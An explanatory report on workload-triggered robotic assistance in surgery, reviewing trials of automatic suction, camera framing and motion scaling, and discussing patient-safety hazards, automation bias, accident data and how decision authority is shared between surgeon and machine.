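| Manual | The surgeon switches to the suction tube and steers it | (starting point) |
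| Surgeon-started | The surgeon presses a pedal, and the robot steers the tube | The surgeon's hands stay on the main task |
| Always-on | Any visible blood | The surgeon need not decide when to start |
| Image-triggered | A pool of blood above a set size | The arm stays out of the way when there is little blood |
| Workload-triggered | A high workload reading while there is blood to remove | Help arrives when the surgeon is most loaded |

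The Purdue trials compared the first version with the last, which combines all four changes. No published study appears to have tested all five versions, or even compared workload-triggered suction with always-on suction.

A workload trigger might do better than an image trigger only because it runs the arm for less time, so the arm blocks the view less. Researchers could check this with a sham trigger that runs the arm for the same total time as the workload trigger, but at moments copied from another participant's session. If people did equally well with the sham, timing the help to their own workload would not have improved their performance.

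Such a trial would need more participants than the Purdue trials, because the differences between automatic versions are likely to be small. In Barragan's trial, the time saved had a standard deviation of about 107 seconds across participants. If the difference between two automatic versions varied as much, detecting an advantage of 30 seconds with 80 percent power would take about 100 participants. Fewer would be enough if the difference varied less, which it might well do, since both versions would spare participants the manual suction.

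### A trial that changed only the trigger

Liang, Tian and colleagues in Hong Kong made this kind of comparison outside surgery in *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026). They had 30 people steer a pair of robot arms to put blocks in a cup, fit test tubes into a rack, and insert a block into a tube held by the other arm. Ten worked without help. For another ten, help started according to a rule about the geometry of the task. For the last ten, it started when software judged from their face, heartbeat and arm movements that they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad.

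The robot gave both assisted groups the same help. It found the object with a camera and moved one arm toward it while the person kept control of the other arm. In the third group, the robot stepped in only after the estimated probability of a negative state had stayed above a threshold for a full second. Once the help started, it continued until the robot finished or something stopped it, even if the person's estimated state improved.

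Participants later watched recordings of themselves and labeled how they had felt. The table combines those labels with results for the test-tube task, which was the hardest.

| | No help | Help triggered by geometry | Help triggered by estimated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of "focused" or "happy", all tasks | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Labels of a negative state, all tasks | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
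| Average share of test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Average time on test-tube task | 155 s | 134 s | 140 s |
| Mental workload in test-tube task (0 to 10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Sense of overall control (0 to 10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Liang and colleagues emphasize that the state-triggered group had 39.7 percent more "productive" labels, meaning focused or happy, than people who had no help. It had 11 percent more than the geometry-triggered group, but it also had more negative labels than that group and completed less of the hardest task. Its members felt more in control but were slightly less satisfied overall.

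Each group had only ten people, and each person tried only one version, so individual ability could account for any of these differences. The researchers report the questionnaire results without significance tests. The state estimates were also poor, matching participants' own labels only 26 percent of the time. Participants were focused for most of the task, so labeling every moment "focused" would probably have been more accurate. This makes it hard to credit the group's better results to well-timed help. The experiment is most useful as a design that surgical researchers could copy, preferably with each person trying every version.

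### Camera framing without a workload trigger

Some of the best evidence that automatic help can reduce workload in real operations comes from a system that isn't triggered by workload. In ordinary keyhole surgery, an assistant holds the camera and has to guess where the surgeon wants to look. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload*, tested software that predicts where the surgeon will work next and centers the picture there.

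The researchers trained the software on videos of completed gallbladder operations. Because each recording shows which tissue the instruments went on to touch, they could label that spot in earlier frames without asking surgeons to mark each one. During an operation, the program predicts the spot from the live picture, crops the picture around it and enlarges the result by up to 1.67 times, without moving the camera. The surgeon sees the adjusted picture on one monitor and the original on another.

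Five surgeons and 12 inexperienced camera assistants performed 12 pairs of gallbladder removals (24 in total) on patients in Wuhan, China. The same surgeon and assistant did both operations in a pair, once with the adjusted picture and once with the original picture on both monitors. Surgeons rated their workload lower with the adjusted picture (p = 0.014). They gave the assistant about three fewer spoken instructions while freeing the gallbladder's duct and artery, and about two fewer while separating the gallbladder from the liver. Brain and pupil measures also pointed to lower workload in those two phases.

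The fall in spoken instructions is more persuasive than the brain signals because it directly indicates that surgeons had less need to correct the view. But the surgeons knew when they had the adjusted picture. Gu and colleagues alternated the order of the two conditions instead of randomizing it, and the two operations in each pair were on different patients. All the assistants had taken part in fewer than five such operations, so surgeons working with experienced assistants might benefit less. The researchers also did not measure whether surgeons got worse at noticing things outside the enlarged area.

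Here the sensors measured the effect of the help but did not trigger it. The framing was available throughout the operation, and surgeons could ignore it by looking at the other monitor. A workload trigger might improve such a system by showing the enlarged picture only when the surgeon needed it, but it would have to work better than letting surgeons choose which screen to look at.

Camera help is also the most studied kind of robotic assistance. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of autonomous surgical assistants, about 70 percent of which were about guiding the camera. Several reported lower workload or shorter task times. The assistants mostly responded to the instruments, the phase of the operation, or the surgeon's gestures and voice. All the tests used physical models, computer simulations or tissue outside the body.

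### Changing motion scaling and force

A robot could also respond to the surgeon by changing how the controls behave, for example by adjusting how far it moves for each centimeter of hand movement (motion scaling). The closest experiment on motion scaling adapted to the type of movement instead of to stress or fatigue. In *A Single Scale Doesn't Fit All*, Yoon, Park and colleagues (2025) built a controller that classifies hand movements as coarse or fine from their speed, direction and distance. It makes the robot move farther per centimeter of hand movement when the movement is coarse than when it is fine.

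Three volunteers moved rings between pegs with a general-purpose robot arm. They needed the clutch often when the robot always moved exactly as far as the hand. Compared with that setting, the adaptive controller cut clutch presses by 66 percent and time by 26 percent. When the robot always moved three times as far as the hand, people were faster than with the adaptive controller but averaged two collisions per attempt, compared with none under the adaptive controller. With only three people, these percentages are very uncertain, but the study compares adaptive control with fixed settings, which the suction trials do not.

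This controller could respond wrongly to a tired surgeon, because it uses slow movement as one sign of fine work. The sleep-deprived surgeons in Dresden moved their dominant hand at about half its rested speed. The controller might shrink the instrument's movements in response, and they would then have to clutch more. Yoon and colleagues mention another controller, by Menon and colleagues, that tracks and reduces the operator's fatigue, but it was developed for remote-controlled robots in general.

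Experiments with force guidance have mainly adapted the guidance to the user's skill. In *Adaptive Surgical Robotic Training Using Real-Time Stylistic Behavior Feedback Through Haptic Cues*, Ershad, Rege and Majewicz Fey (2021) trained software to recognize movements that looked tense, jittery, rough or otherwise unskilled. When it detected such a movement during a simulated reaching task, the hand control pushed back. A spring-like force improved four of the six movement styles studied and shortened the task. A "tense" movement might come from stress, but the software learned the label from online raters who watched videos of surgical exercises, so it detected tense-looking movement rather than stress itself.

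Guidance does not always help learners. Oquendo, Coad and colleagues (2023), in *Haptic Guidance and Haptic Error Amplification*, had 40 surgical novices practice moving a ring along a virtual wire for five days. One group felt a force guiding them toward the path, another felt a force pushing them away from it, and a third felt neither. The guided group performed worst on the last day, while the group pushed away from the path improved the most. People who strayed far from the path at the start benefited more from guidance than others did. Matching the force to a trainee's initial skill may therefore make sense, although this experiment did not adjust the force from moment to moment.

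In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024), a robot that helps drill screw holes in the spine responds to the surgeon's attention in the opposite way to the suction arm. While the surgeon concentrates on the drilling, the robot supplies most of the force. If the surgeon looks distracted, the robot gradually stops pushing and leaves the drilling to the surgeon, but still prevents the drill from moving sideways. It presumably stops pushing because a robot should not keep drilling toward the spinal cord when the surgeon isn't paying attention.

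Three participants tried this shared-control system, as well as full robot control and full human control, and the shared system scored best for safety and ergonomics. Three people are too few for firm conclusions, but the design shows that a system can respond to a sensed lapse without increasing automation. A surgeon overloaded by bleeding may benefit from more help, while one who has stopped watching may need the robot to pause.

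Nobody appears to have used sensed workload, stress or fatigue to change a robot's help during an operation on a patient. *Unraveling the Connection* (2025), a study of workload in robotic surgery, still describes robots that adjust their assistance to the surgeon's mental state as future work.

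## How can automatic changes in assistance endanger a patient?

Workload-triggered help has not been tested in trials on patients, so the evidence on its dangers comes from accidents with ordinary surgical robots, simulator and image-reading experiments, and reasoning about how such a system would work. The table lists four ways a change in assistance could lead to an injury.

| Change | Possible cause | Possible route to injury | Evidence |
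|---|---|---|---|
| Help starts without need | The software rates a calm surgeon as overloaded | An arm blocks the view or knocks an instrument that is touching tissue | Simulator: the Purdue suction tube may have blocked the view |
| Help starts late | The software is still collecting data, or a sensor has lost contact | Blood hides the torn vessel while the surgeon is too busy to clear it | Reasoning from the delays of tested classifiers |
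| Help stops during a difficult step | The workload estimate falls, or a safety limit halts the arm | Tissue that the arm was holding falls across a blade | One halt in a rabbit, without injury; otherwise reasoning |
| The controls change unnoticed | The system alters the motion scaling | The instrument travels farther than the surgeon intended | Arithmetic |

### Help at the wrong moment

False starts could be common, since more than two-thirds of the alerts in the earlier illustration were false. The harm from a false start depends on what the robot does next. Recentering the camera might only annoy the surgeon. But an arm that, like the one at Purdue, did not steer around other instruments could knock a needle holder while the needle was halfway through an artery wall.

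Late assistance poses a different danger. Suppose a vessel bleeds at 60 milliliters a minute and the software needs 25 seconds of data before it moves the arm. About 25 milliliters of blood collects in that time, which may be enough to hide a small vessel. The surgeon may already be closing a clip on the bleeding point when the arm moves into the same space.

Stopping assistance can be more dangerous than starting it, depending on the task. If a suction tube withdraws, blood builds up over several seconds and the surgeon can see it happening, but if an arm holding the liver out of the way lets go, the liver drops at once. Switching off is therefore not a safe default for every kind of assistance.

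### A change in motion scaling

Suppose a robot changes its motion scaling from 3:1 to 5:1 when it estimates that the surgeon is stressed, so that a 10-millimeter hand movement moves the instrument 2 millimeters instead of 3.3. The surgeon gets used to this over ten minutes. The stress estimate then falls, the robot returns to 3:1, and the same hand movement moves the tip 3.3 millimeters, two-thirds farther than the surgeon expects. If the tip started 2.5 millimeters from a vein, a movement meant to stop half a millimeter short of the vein would instead carry the tip 0.8 millimeters past its surface.

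In this example, the instrument overshoots when the robot withdraws its assistance because it classifies the surgeon as calm. A surgeon moving slowly would probably see the tip going too far and stop. But at a hand speed of five centimeters a second, the whole movement takes a fifth of a second, about as long as people need to react to something they see. If the robot instead added assistance, the instrument would fall short, which is less likely to cut anything but could leave a stitch holding too little tissue.

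Changing the scaling ratio could move the instrument while the surgeon's hand is still. Suppose the software sets the tip's position by dividing the hand's distance from a fixed center point by the ratio. With the hand 60 millimeters from the center, the tip would be at 12 millimeters under 5:1 and at 20 millimeters under 3:1, so switching from 5:1 to 3:1 would make it jump 8 millimeters. Software that adds up small increments of hand movement avoids the jump, but it doesn't prevent the overshoot on the next movement.

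Automatic scaling can also work well, as it did for Yoon's three volunteers, whose hand movements determined the ratio. But people cannot feel their brain waves cross a threshold. If brain waves controlled the ratio, a surgeon who got no clear signal would learn of a change only from how the instrument moved.

### Help that switches itself off

A trigger with a single threshold also has a problem when the help works. Suppose a surgeon's workload score is 0.75 without help and 0.55 with it. The robot helps whenever the score is above 0.65, and the software updates the score every 25 seconds.

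| Window | Help during the window | Score | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | 0.75 | Starts helping |
| 2 | On | 0.55 | Stops helping |
| 3 | Off | 0.75 | Starts helping |
| 4 | On | 0.55 | Stops helping |

The operation is equally difficult throughout. The score falls only because the robot is helping, but the software treats the fall as a sign that the surgeon no longer needs help. In a difficult step lasting ten minutes, the arm would enter the field 12 times, risking a collision each time. The surgeon would also have trouble planning around the arm because it would be gone half the time.

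Any threshold between 0.55 and 0.75 would cause the same switching. Below that range, the help would stay on once it had started, and above it, the help would never start. More effective help makes the problem worse because it lowers the score further, which widens the range of thresholds that cause switching.

Real scores would be less regular than those in the example. In the Purdue trial, the average workload index was about 0.06 lower with the triggered arm, a much smaller difference than in the example. Random variation from one window to the next could easily be larger than that, and it can move a score back and forth across a threshold even if the help has no effect on workload. The Hong Kong system avoided some of this by continuing to help until the robot had finished.

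### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about what an automated system is doing or which controls are active. It can happen even at an ordinary console, for instance when a surgeon forgets that the clutch has disconnected a hand control. But the surgeon pressed the clutch, and can work out much of the robot's state by remembering that. A robot that can choose among three scaling ratios and turn a suction arm and automatic camera framing on or off has 12 possible combinations of settings, and the surgeon may not have chosen any of them.

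*Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) looks at the problem in cars and aircraft. In one example, a pilot hands control to an autopilot, which then does something the pilot does not understand. The paper suggests that the confusion may come partly from a disagreement between what the person intends and what the automation does. If so, a better display would help only partly, because it would explain an action that the person did not want. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it applies easily to surgical robots that mix the surgeon's commands with their own.

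One such research robot, in *Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot Based on Context-Aware Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2022), moves by a weighted sum of the two commands and adjusts the weight as it recognizes a new stage of the task. In simplified form, with *w* as the robot's share:

instrument movement = (1 − *w*) × surgeon's command + *w* × robot's command

Suppose the surgeon pulls an instrument 4 millimeters away from a vessel while the robot's program commands 2 millimeters toward it. If the robot's share of control is a quarter, the instrument moves 2.5 millimeters away. If the share is three quarters, the instrument moves half a millimeter toward the vessel. A surgeon who believed the share was still a quarter would have no reason to expect this. According to the shared-control paper, systems of this kind can be forced either to override the operator or to hand back all control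 when their commands conflict.

Such mixing could change within a single stitch. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025), which Intuitive Surgical partly funded, describes a da Vinci research robot that recognizes which part of a stitch the surgeon is making, estimates the intended movement and adapts its control to match. Neither robot senses the surgeon's workload. If a workload trigger were added, the robot's share of control could change for a reason unrelated to anything visible in the operation.

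### Accepting the machine's mistakes

A surgeon who knows what the robot is doing may still let it do the wrong thing because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or action even when it is wrong. People can also overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of both from aviation and monitoring work, and notes that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is held accountable.

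*The surgeon in the loop* (2026), from the surgical newsletter STITCHES, summarizes a 2026 study by Morais, Godbole and colleagues in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons judged 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a working AI. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect overlays (60.6 percent) and 76.9 percent of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.4 percent.

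Those percentages imply that the surgeons reviewed about 160 correct overlays. If so, 31 percent of all the overlays were wrong, as were 26 percent of those the surgeons accepted. Their review therefore made an accepted overlay only slightly more reliable than an unreviewed one, and they also rejected about 37 correct overlays.

These surgeons might have done better or worse in a live operation, where they could have pulled the tissue aside or moved the camera to check, but would also have had to deal with bleeding. The acceptance rate also does not show how often an overlay changed a surgeon's mind, because a surgeon might have picked the same wrong line without it.

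In *Stuck on Suggestions*, an online experiment by Aubreville (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The AI improved accuracy overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct judgments at a rate of 7 percent. Some of the estimates were made under time pressure, which did not make the experts give in to wrong advice more often but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. This is worrying for a robot designed to step in when the surgeon is overloaded, although estimating cell percentages is very different from operating.

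The danger may depend largely on how reliable the machine has seemed so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Surgeons might come to trust a suction arm in the same way after it had worked well for ten operations, though few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong 30 percent of the time.

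An AI overlay may make experienced surgeons less likely to recognize an injury. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, a randomized study using videos of real injuries, surgeons with a skill certificate recognized one of the injuries 70.4 percent of the time with an overlay and 84.6 percent of the time without it. The difference could be due to chance, and uncertified surgeons did better with the overlay. The researchers cautiously suggest that the overlay may distract people who already know where to look.

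Evidence from live surgery is encouraging but limited. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* reports that an overlay ran during six pituitary operations without measurably distracting the surgeon. However, users criticized its accuracy at the carotid arteries, where a mistake would be especially dangerous.

All these experiments tested advice, which has no effect on the patient until the surgeon acts on it. When a robotic arm moves by itself, the surgeon has to act to prevent a mistake, so hesitating can allow a wrong movement. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept an AI's recommendation without enough scrutiny. If the arm moves automatically, the same passivity can harm the patient even when the surgeon has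 a stop button.

An adaptive robot could also mislead a surgeon by failing to help. A surgeon who usually gets help when overloaded might take its absence as a sign of coping well, even if a loose electrode had kept the robot from detecting the overload.

### Taking over suddenly

The system is most likely to be helping when it is hardest for the surgeon to take back control. If a suction arm fails during a bleed, the surgeon has to notice, work out what the arm has already done, find the tube on the screen, switch a hand control to it and clear the blood, perhaps while holding a needle in the tissue. On the scale in the switching example, workload would rise from 0.55 to at least 0.75 within moments.

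The surgeon in the rabbit experiment had an easier takeover, because the program had not yet moved anything.

Hospital teams already have to deal with robots that fail. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2026) reviews an analysis of US reports on the da Vinci robot from 2000 to 2013. About 10 percent of the reported events interrupted the procedure. Teams restarted the system in 3.1 percent of events and switched to surgery without the robot in 7.3 percent. These figures don't measure how well the takeovers went.

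Taking over also requires skills that the surgeon may have stopped using. *The digital scalpel* compares this with aviation, where autopilots made flying much safer but pilots who relied on them heavily lost some manual skill and awareness. Some clinical evidence comes from a colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths less often after they had become used to working with it. In comments published by Science Media Centre España, the computer scientist Allan Tucker called the study solid but noted that it covered only one AI system and that the endoscopy department had gone through other major changes.

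An adaptive robot that took over a task when the work was hardest would deprive the surgeon of practice in those conditions, even if the surgeon still did the task by hand most of the time. A surgeon could suction blood by hand in every quiet operation for years and never do it during a serious bleed. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes judging trainees by whether they still perform well once the guidance is removed. For a surgeon who works with an adaptive robot, that test would have to include an emergency.

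Surgical teams also need to practice the methods they might switch to if a robot fails. One is ordinary keyhole surgery, and *Is the robotic revolution stunting surgical skills?* (Lazar and Ferzli, 2024) describes its decline in the United States as robots have spread. On Robohub, a researcher who had watched nearly a thousand hours of robotic and open surgery warned that the intense focus on safety and effectiveness seemed to be compromising the training of new robotic surgeons.

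### What accident reports can establish

The US reports come from MAUDE, an FDA database to which manufacturers, hospitals and others report problems with medical devices. The analysis that Keenan and colleagues review found 10,624 reports on the da Vinci over 14 years and about 1.75 million operations, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 onward, there were about 83 reports of injury or death per 100,000 operations.

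In the most common malfunctions, burnt or broken pieces of instruments fell into the patient (14.7 percent of reports) or electricity arced from an instrument (10.5 percent). These had little to do with control. Instruments activated unintentionally in 8.6 percent of reports, and system or software errors accounted for 5 percent. These last two categories are closest to the hazards of automatic assistance, but "unintended activation" could mean a software fault, a damaged cable or a foot on the wrong pedal.

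*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 546 adverse events in reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, of which 304 were hardware failures during the operation.

At least one court case has involved a robot arm apparently moving by itself. Keenan and colleagues list a gallbladder removal in which the patient's liver was torn. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and it ended in a $700,000 settlement. The settlement did not decide between the two allegations, so the case does not establish that the robot caused the injury.

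Reports of harm linked to the robot can also include cases where the robot worked properly. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* sorted 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 and classed 2,084 as involving harm. In its example of harm, a surgeon misidentified the anatomy and cut an artery, and the patient died. Nothing in the description suggests a fault in the robot.

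The numbers are unreliable in other ways. *Food and Drug Administration Database Secondary Analysis* examined reports on instruments for operating inside the womb. It had to remove duplicates and found that many entries lacked basic details about the device. A report may also concern a device that failed before anyone used it on a patient. Those instruments were not robots, but reports on surgical robots go into the same database.

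The database also omits failures that nobody reported. Dividing the reported da Vinci malfunctions by the number of operations gives a rate of about 0.5 percent. In *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, surgeons recorded malfunctions in 3.4 percent of 295 operations with a different robot, the Senhance, which is about seven times the da Vinci rate. Some of that gap may come from the robot itself or from a broader definition of a malfunction, but a hospital study that documents every operation will also include minor faults that no one would report to the FDA. Six of the 295 patients had complications, and the researchers judged that the robot had probably caused one of them, a bladder injury.

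For an adaptive robot, investigators would need to know the workload estimate, what the robot changed, and what the surgeon believed it was doing. A short written account after the operation is unlikely to include the workload estimate, and the surgeon may not be able to reconstruct what they believed at the time.

### The risk of withholding help

These hazards have to be compared with the mistakes surgeons make without automation, since some assistance prevents mistakes. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose where to cut during robotic stomach operations, and experts rated the safety of the lines they chose. With AI marking the anatomy, the odds of an unsafe line were 75 percent lower (odds ratio 0.25, confidence interval 0.15 to 0.41). If 20 percent of lines were unsafe without the AI, about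 6 percent would be unsafe with it.

This does not contradict Morais and colleagues, who asked what surgeons do when an overlay is wrong, because a tool can prevent many errors and still cause some new ones. Whether it helps overall depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

The same reasoning applies to a trigger. If 31 percent of alerts are correct, acting on all of them does more good than harm only if the average benefit of a correct alert is more than about 2.2 times the average harm of a false one:

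0.31 × benefit > 0.69 × harm

An enlarged picture on a second monitor would probably pass this test, because the surgeon can ignore it. A robotic arm moving among blood vessels might fail even if nearly every unneeded movement were harmless, because one torn artery could outweigh hundreds of small time savings.

Making a system more cautious also has a drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld its doubtful predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but the clinicians missed more cases. A cautious workload trigger would involve a similar tradeoff. In the earlier illustration, the version with the fewest false alerts would leave the surgeon without help in 15 high-workload windows instead of nine.

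## How can assistance adapt while the surgeon keeps control?

Even if engineers cannot make a workload trigger more accurate, they can limit what the robot does when it fires. For example, the robot could offer to move an arm instead of moving it immediately. Researchers disagree about which is better. Some argue that a person should always decide when automatic help starts, while others respond that the person may be too overloaded to decide.

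### One bleed, four arrangements

Suppose a surgeon is stitching with both hands when a small vessel starts to bleed at 60 milliliters a minute. A robot arm with a suction tube is idle nearby. The table shows four ways to divide the decision to use it.

| Arrangement | What starts the suction | If the surgeon does not reply | What stops it | Extra work for the surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon requests help | The surgeon's pedal | The arm stays where it is | The surgeon's pedal | Noticing the need and remembering the pedal |
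| The system suggests and waits | The surgeon's approval | The arm stays where it is | The surgeon, or the end of the job | Reading and answering a question |
| The system acts unless refused | The end of a countdown, say five seconds | The arm starts | The surgeon, or the end of the job | Judging the plan before time runs out |
| The system acts and reports | The trigger | The arm has already started | The surgeon, or the end of the job | Noticing the report and checking the arm |

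The last three correspond to levels 5, 6 and 7 on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, as presented in Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003). At level 1 the computer offers no assistance, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

The vessel loses one milliliter of blood a second. If the surgeon presses the pedal after five seconds, the arm starts suction when 5 milliliters have collected. With a workload trigger that needs 25 seconds of data, suction would start at 25 milliliters if the system acted and then reported, at 28 if the surgeon took three seconds to approve a suggestion, and at 30 after a five-second countdown. The pedal is the quickest of the four if the surgeon presses it. If the surgeon is too absorbed to press the pedal or approve the suggestion, suction never starts under those two arrangements.

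### The case for letting the system act

Under the principle of human-centered automation, which is influential in aviation, a person must keep final authority over an automated system. Inagaki points out that this rules out level 6 and above, so under a strict reading, the surgeon could use only the first two arrangements.

William Rouse, who helped to develop adaptive aiding in the 1970s, raised the strongest objection to that principle, which is that the people who most need help have the least attention to spare for requesting it. Anyone with enough attention to instruct and supervise an aid could probably have done the task without one.

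Some experiments that Inagaki reviews support Rouse. Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993) found that people who grew fatigued while doing several tasks at once were less likely to switch on automation, even when they were supposed to. In a second experiment, when workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, leaving the choice to people seemed to work less well than leaving it to the computer. Both results matter here because adaptive assistance is meant partly for tired surgeons, and bleeding can start abruptly.

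Inagaki's own analysis is about an engine failure during takeoff. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and start braking, and should brake only if the aircraft is still below a critical speed. Using a probability model that allowed for false alarms and hesitation, Inagaki proved that the pilot should decide whether to brake when the aircraft is well below the critical speed, but the computer should decide when the aircraft is very close to that speed and the pilot might hesitate. Surgery seldom offers such a clear case, because an aircraft's computer measures speed precisely and chooses between two actions, whereas a suction robot would have a rough estimate of the surgeon's workload and many possible movements.

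Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked through a similar problem for cars. A computer watches for sudden braking by the car ahead and checks whether the driver has reacted. If not, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. In simplified form:

chance that a warning prevents the crash = *d* × *n* × *r*

chance that automatic braking prevents it = *d* × *n*

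Here *d* is the chance that the computer detects the danger, *n* the chance that it correctly detects the driver's inaction, and *r* the chance that the driver responds to the warning. Automatic braking does not depend on *r*, so it prevents at least as many crashes as a warning. Both systems go off by mistake equally often, but a false warning is annoying, while braking for no reason can get the car hit from behind.

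The same reasoning applies to the suction arm. Suppose the detector from the earlier illustration, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80 percent, runs on 1,000 windows of data. Suppose also that help is needed in 100 of them and that the surgeon turns down every false suggestion.

| Arrangement | Windows in which needed help arrives | Unneeded arm movements |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts and reports | 80 | 180 |
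| The system suggests; the surgeon accepts 70% of correct suggestions | 56 | 0 |
| The system suggests; the surgeon accepts 20% of correct suggestions | 16 | 0 |

If the surgeon accepts 70 percent of the correct suggestions, acting automatically provides help in 24 more windows but causes 180 unneeded movements, or 7.5 for each extra window. If the surgeon accepts only 20 percent, there are 2.8 unneeded movements for each extra window. Rouse's argument therefore depends on how often overloaded surgeons fail to answer, which surgical researchers do not appear to have measured. The calculation also somewhat understates the drawbacks of suggestions, because 260 of them would interrupt the surgeon, and automation bias would lead the surgeon to accept some of the false ones.

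A simpler trigger, also drawn from the driving model, is the surgeon's inaction. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a car can easily detect whether the driver is braking. A surgical robot can likewise detect from its own controls whether the surgeon is moving the suction tube. An arm could therefore respond when the surgeon has not dealt with visible bleeding, and the surgeon would not need to wear a head sensor. But inaction can be deliberate. A surgeon may leave a pool of blood for ten seconds to finish the stitch that will stop the bleeding.

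Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do but dislike being stopped from doing what they want. In the driving-simulator experiments they describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. Drivers were less willing to accept a system that blocked an unsafe lane change, although it prevented accidents better than a warning did. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so real systems might meet more resistance. If the conjecture holds for surgeons, they would accept automatic suction more easily than a robot that held back their scissors.

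Inagaki and Sheridan propose letting the person override the system as a remedy. For example, the car could make the wheel stiffer instead of ignoring the driver's steering, so that a determined driver could still change lanes. They defend the system's power to start an action, but want the person to be able to reverse it.

### Experiments on who should choose

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both approaches on students doing tasks modeled on a pilot's work. The students kept a moving circle on a target, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched for failures in an automated system. Automation could take over only the first task, tracking.

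In one experiment, software estimated each student's mental engagement from EEG and used the estimate to switch the tracking between manual and automatic. Each student had a matched control who received the same switches at the same times, regardless of the control's own EEG. In a second experiment, students pressed a key whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic tracking. Their matched controls received the same periods of automation but could not choose them. The final analysis of each experiment included 36 students.

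| Average result | EEG trigger | Matched controls | Student's choice | Matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Fuel-task error | 160 | 146 | 183 | 128 |
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |

Matching the help to a student's own EEG rather than someone else's made no significant difference to workload or to performance on any of the three tasks. The Purdue suction trials lacked this kind of sham comparison. The one encouraging result concerned students with complacent attitudes toward automation. They were less aware of the surrounding instruments than other students when the switches came from someone else's brain waves, but not when the switches came from their own.

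Students who used the key to choose when to get help reported significantly more workload than their controls and did worse on the fuel task, although both groups received the same amount of automation. Bailey and colleagues conclude that deciding when to use the help had become an extra task. The only significant difference between the two experiments was that students who chose reported more workload than those with the EEG trigger.

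That finding may not carry over to a suction pedal. The effect of each key press lasted only ten seconds, so the students had to keep deciding whether to press it again, whereas a surgeon could press a pedal once and let the arm clear the whole pool. Students who pressed the key more often also reported more workload, but students who were struggling would press it more anyway. The evidence for this link looks stronger than it is, because the statistics imply 54 data points when there were only 18 students, who each rated their workload once.

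Other experiments favor letting people choose whether to use automation. Inagaki describes one by Hancock, Arthur and Caird (1991) in which people managed resources more efficiently when they decided for themselves whether to automate tracking. That is nearly the opposite of what Bailey and colleagues found on a similar set of tasks. Hilburn and colleagues (1993) compared automation that needed a person's approval with automation that started by itself, and found a slight disadvantage when the computer started it.

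Experiments with a simulated industrial plant tested letting people choose the level of automation while under stress from noise. In one, 36 people trained for three hours and then ran the plant for four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. Events in the plant changed the level of automation for one group, and participants' own performance changed it for another. The third group chose the level themselves. No group clearly performed best. The group that chose managed the plant more actively and felt more confident, while the group whose performance controlled the automation reported the most workload, fatigue and anxiety.

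In the other plant experiment, all 60 participants controlled the automation, but some chose freely, some were prompted to choose and some were required to. They chose more automation when there was noise, which partly explains why the noise harmed them less. Requiring a choice had marginal advantages. Stressed people can therefore ask for help, at least after hours of training and when the stress is steady noise, but a sudden bleed is a harder test.

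Few experiments compare the other arrangements. Inagaki describes a study by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki (2001) that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a computer simulation of a nuclear plant emergency. Expected completion time was shortest when operators had a limited time to refuse an action (level 6), and workload was lowest when the automation acted first and reported afterward (level 7). But the operators were also simulated, so these results depend on assumptions about how people respond.

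Adaptive systems can also outperform systems that do not adapt. Aygun, Fu and colleagues had pairs of people work with two robots on a simulated space station in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*. Teams performed better when the robots changed their behavior in response to workload estimated from pupil size. Like Purdue's comparison, this one does not show whether people would have done as well if they had chosen the robots' behavior themselves.

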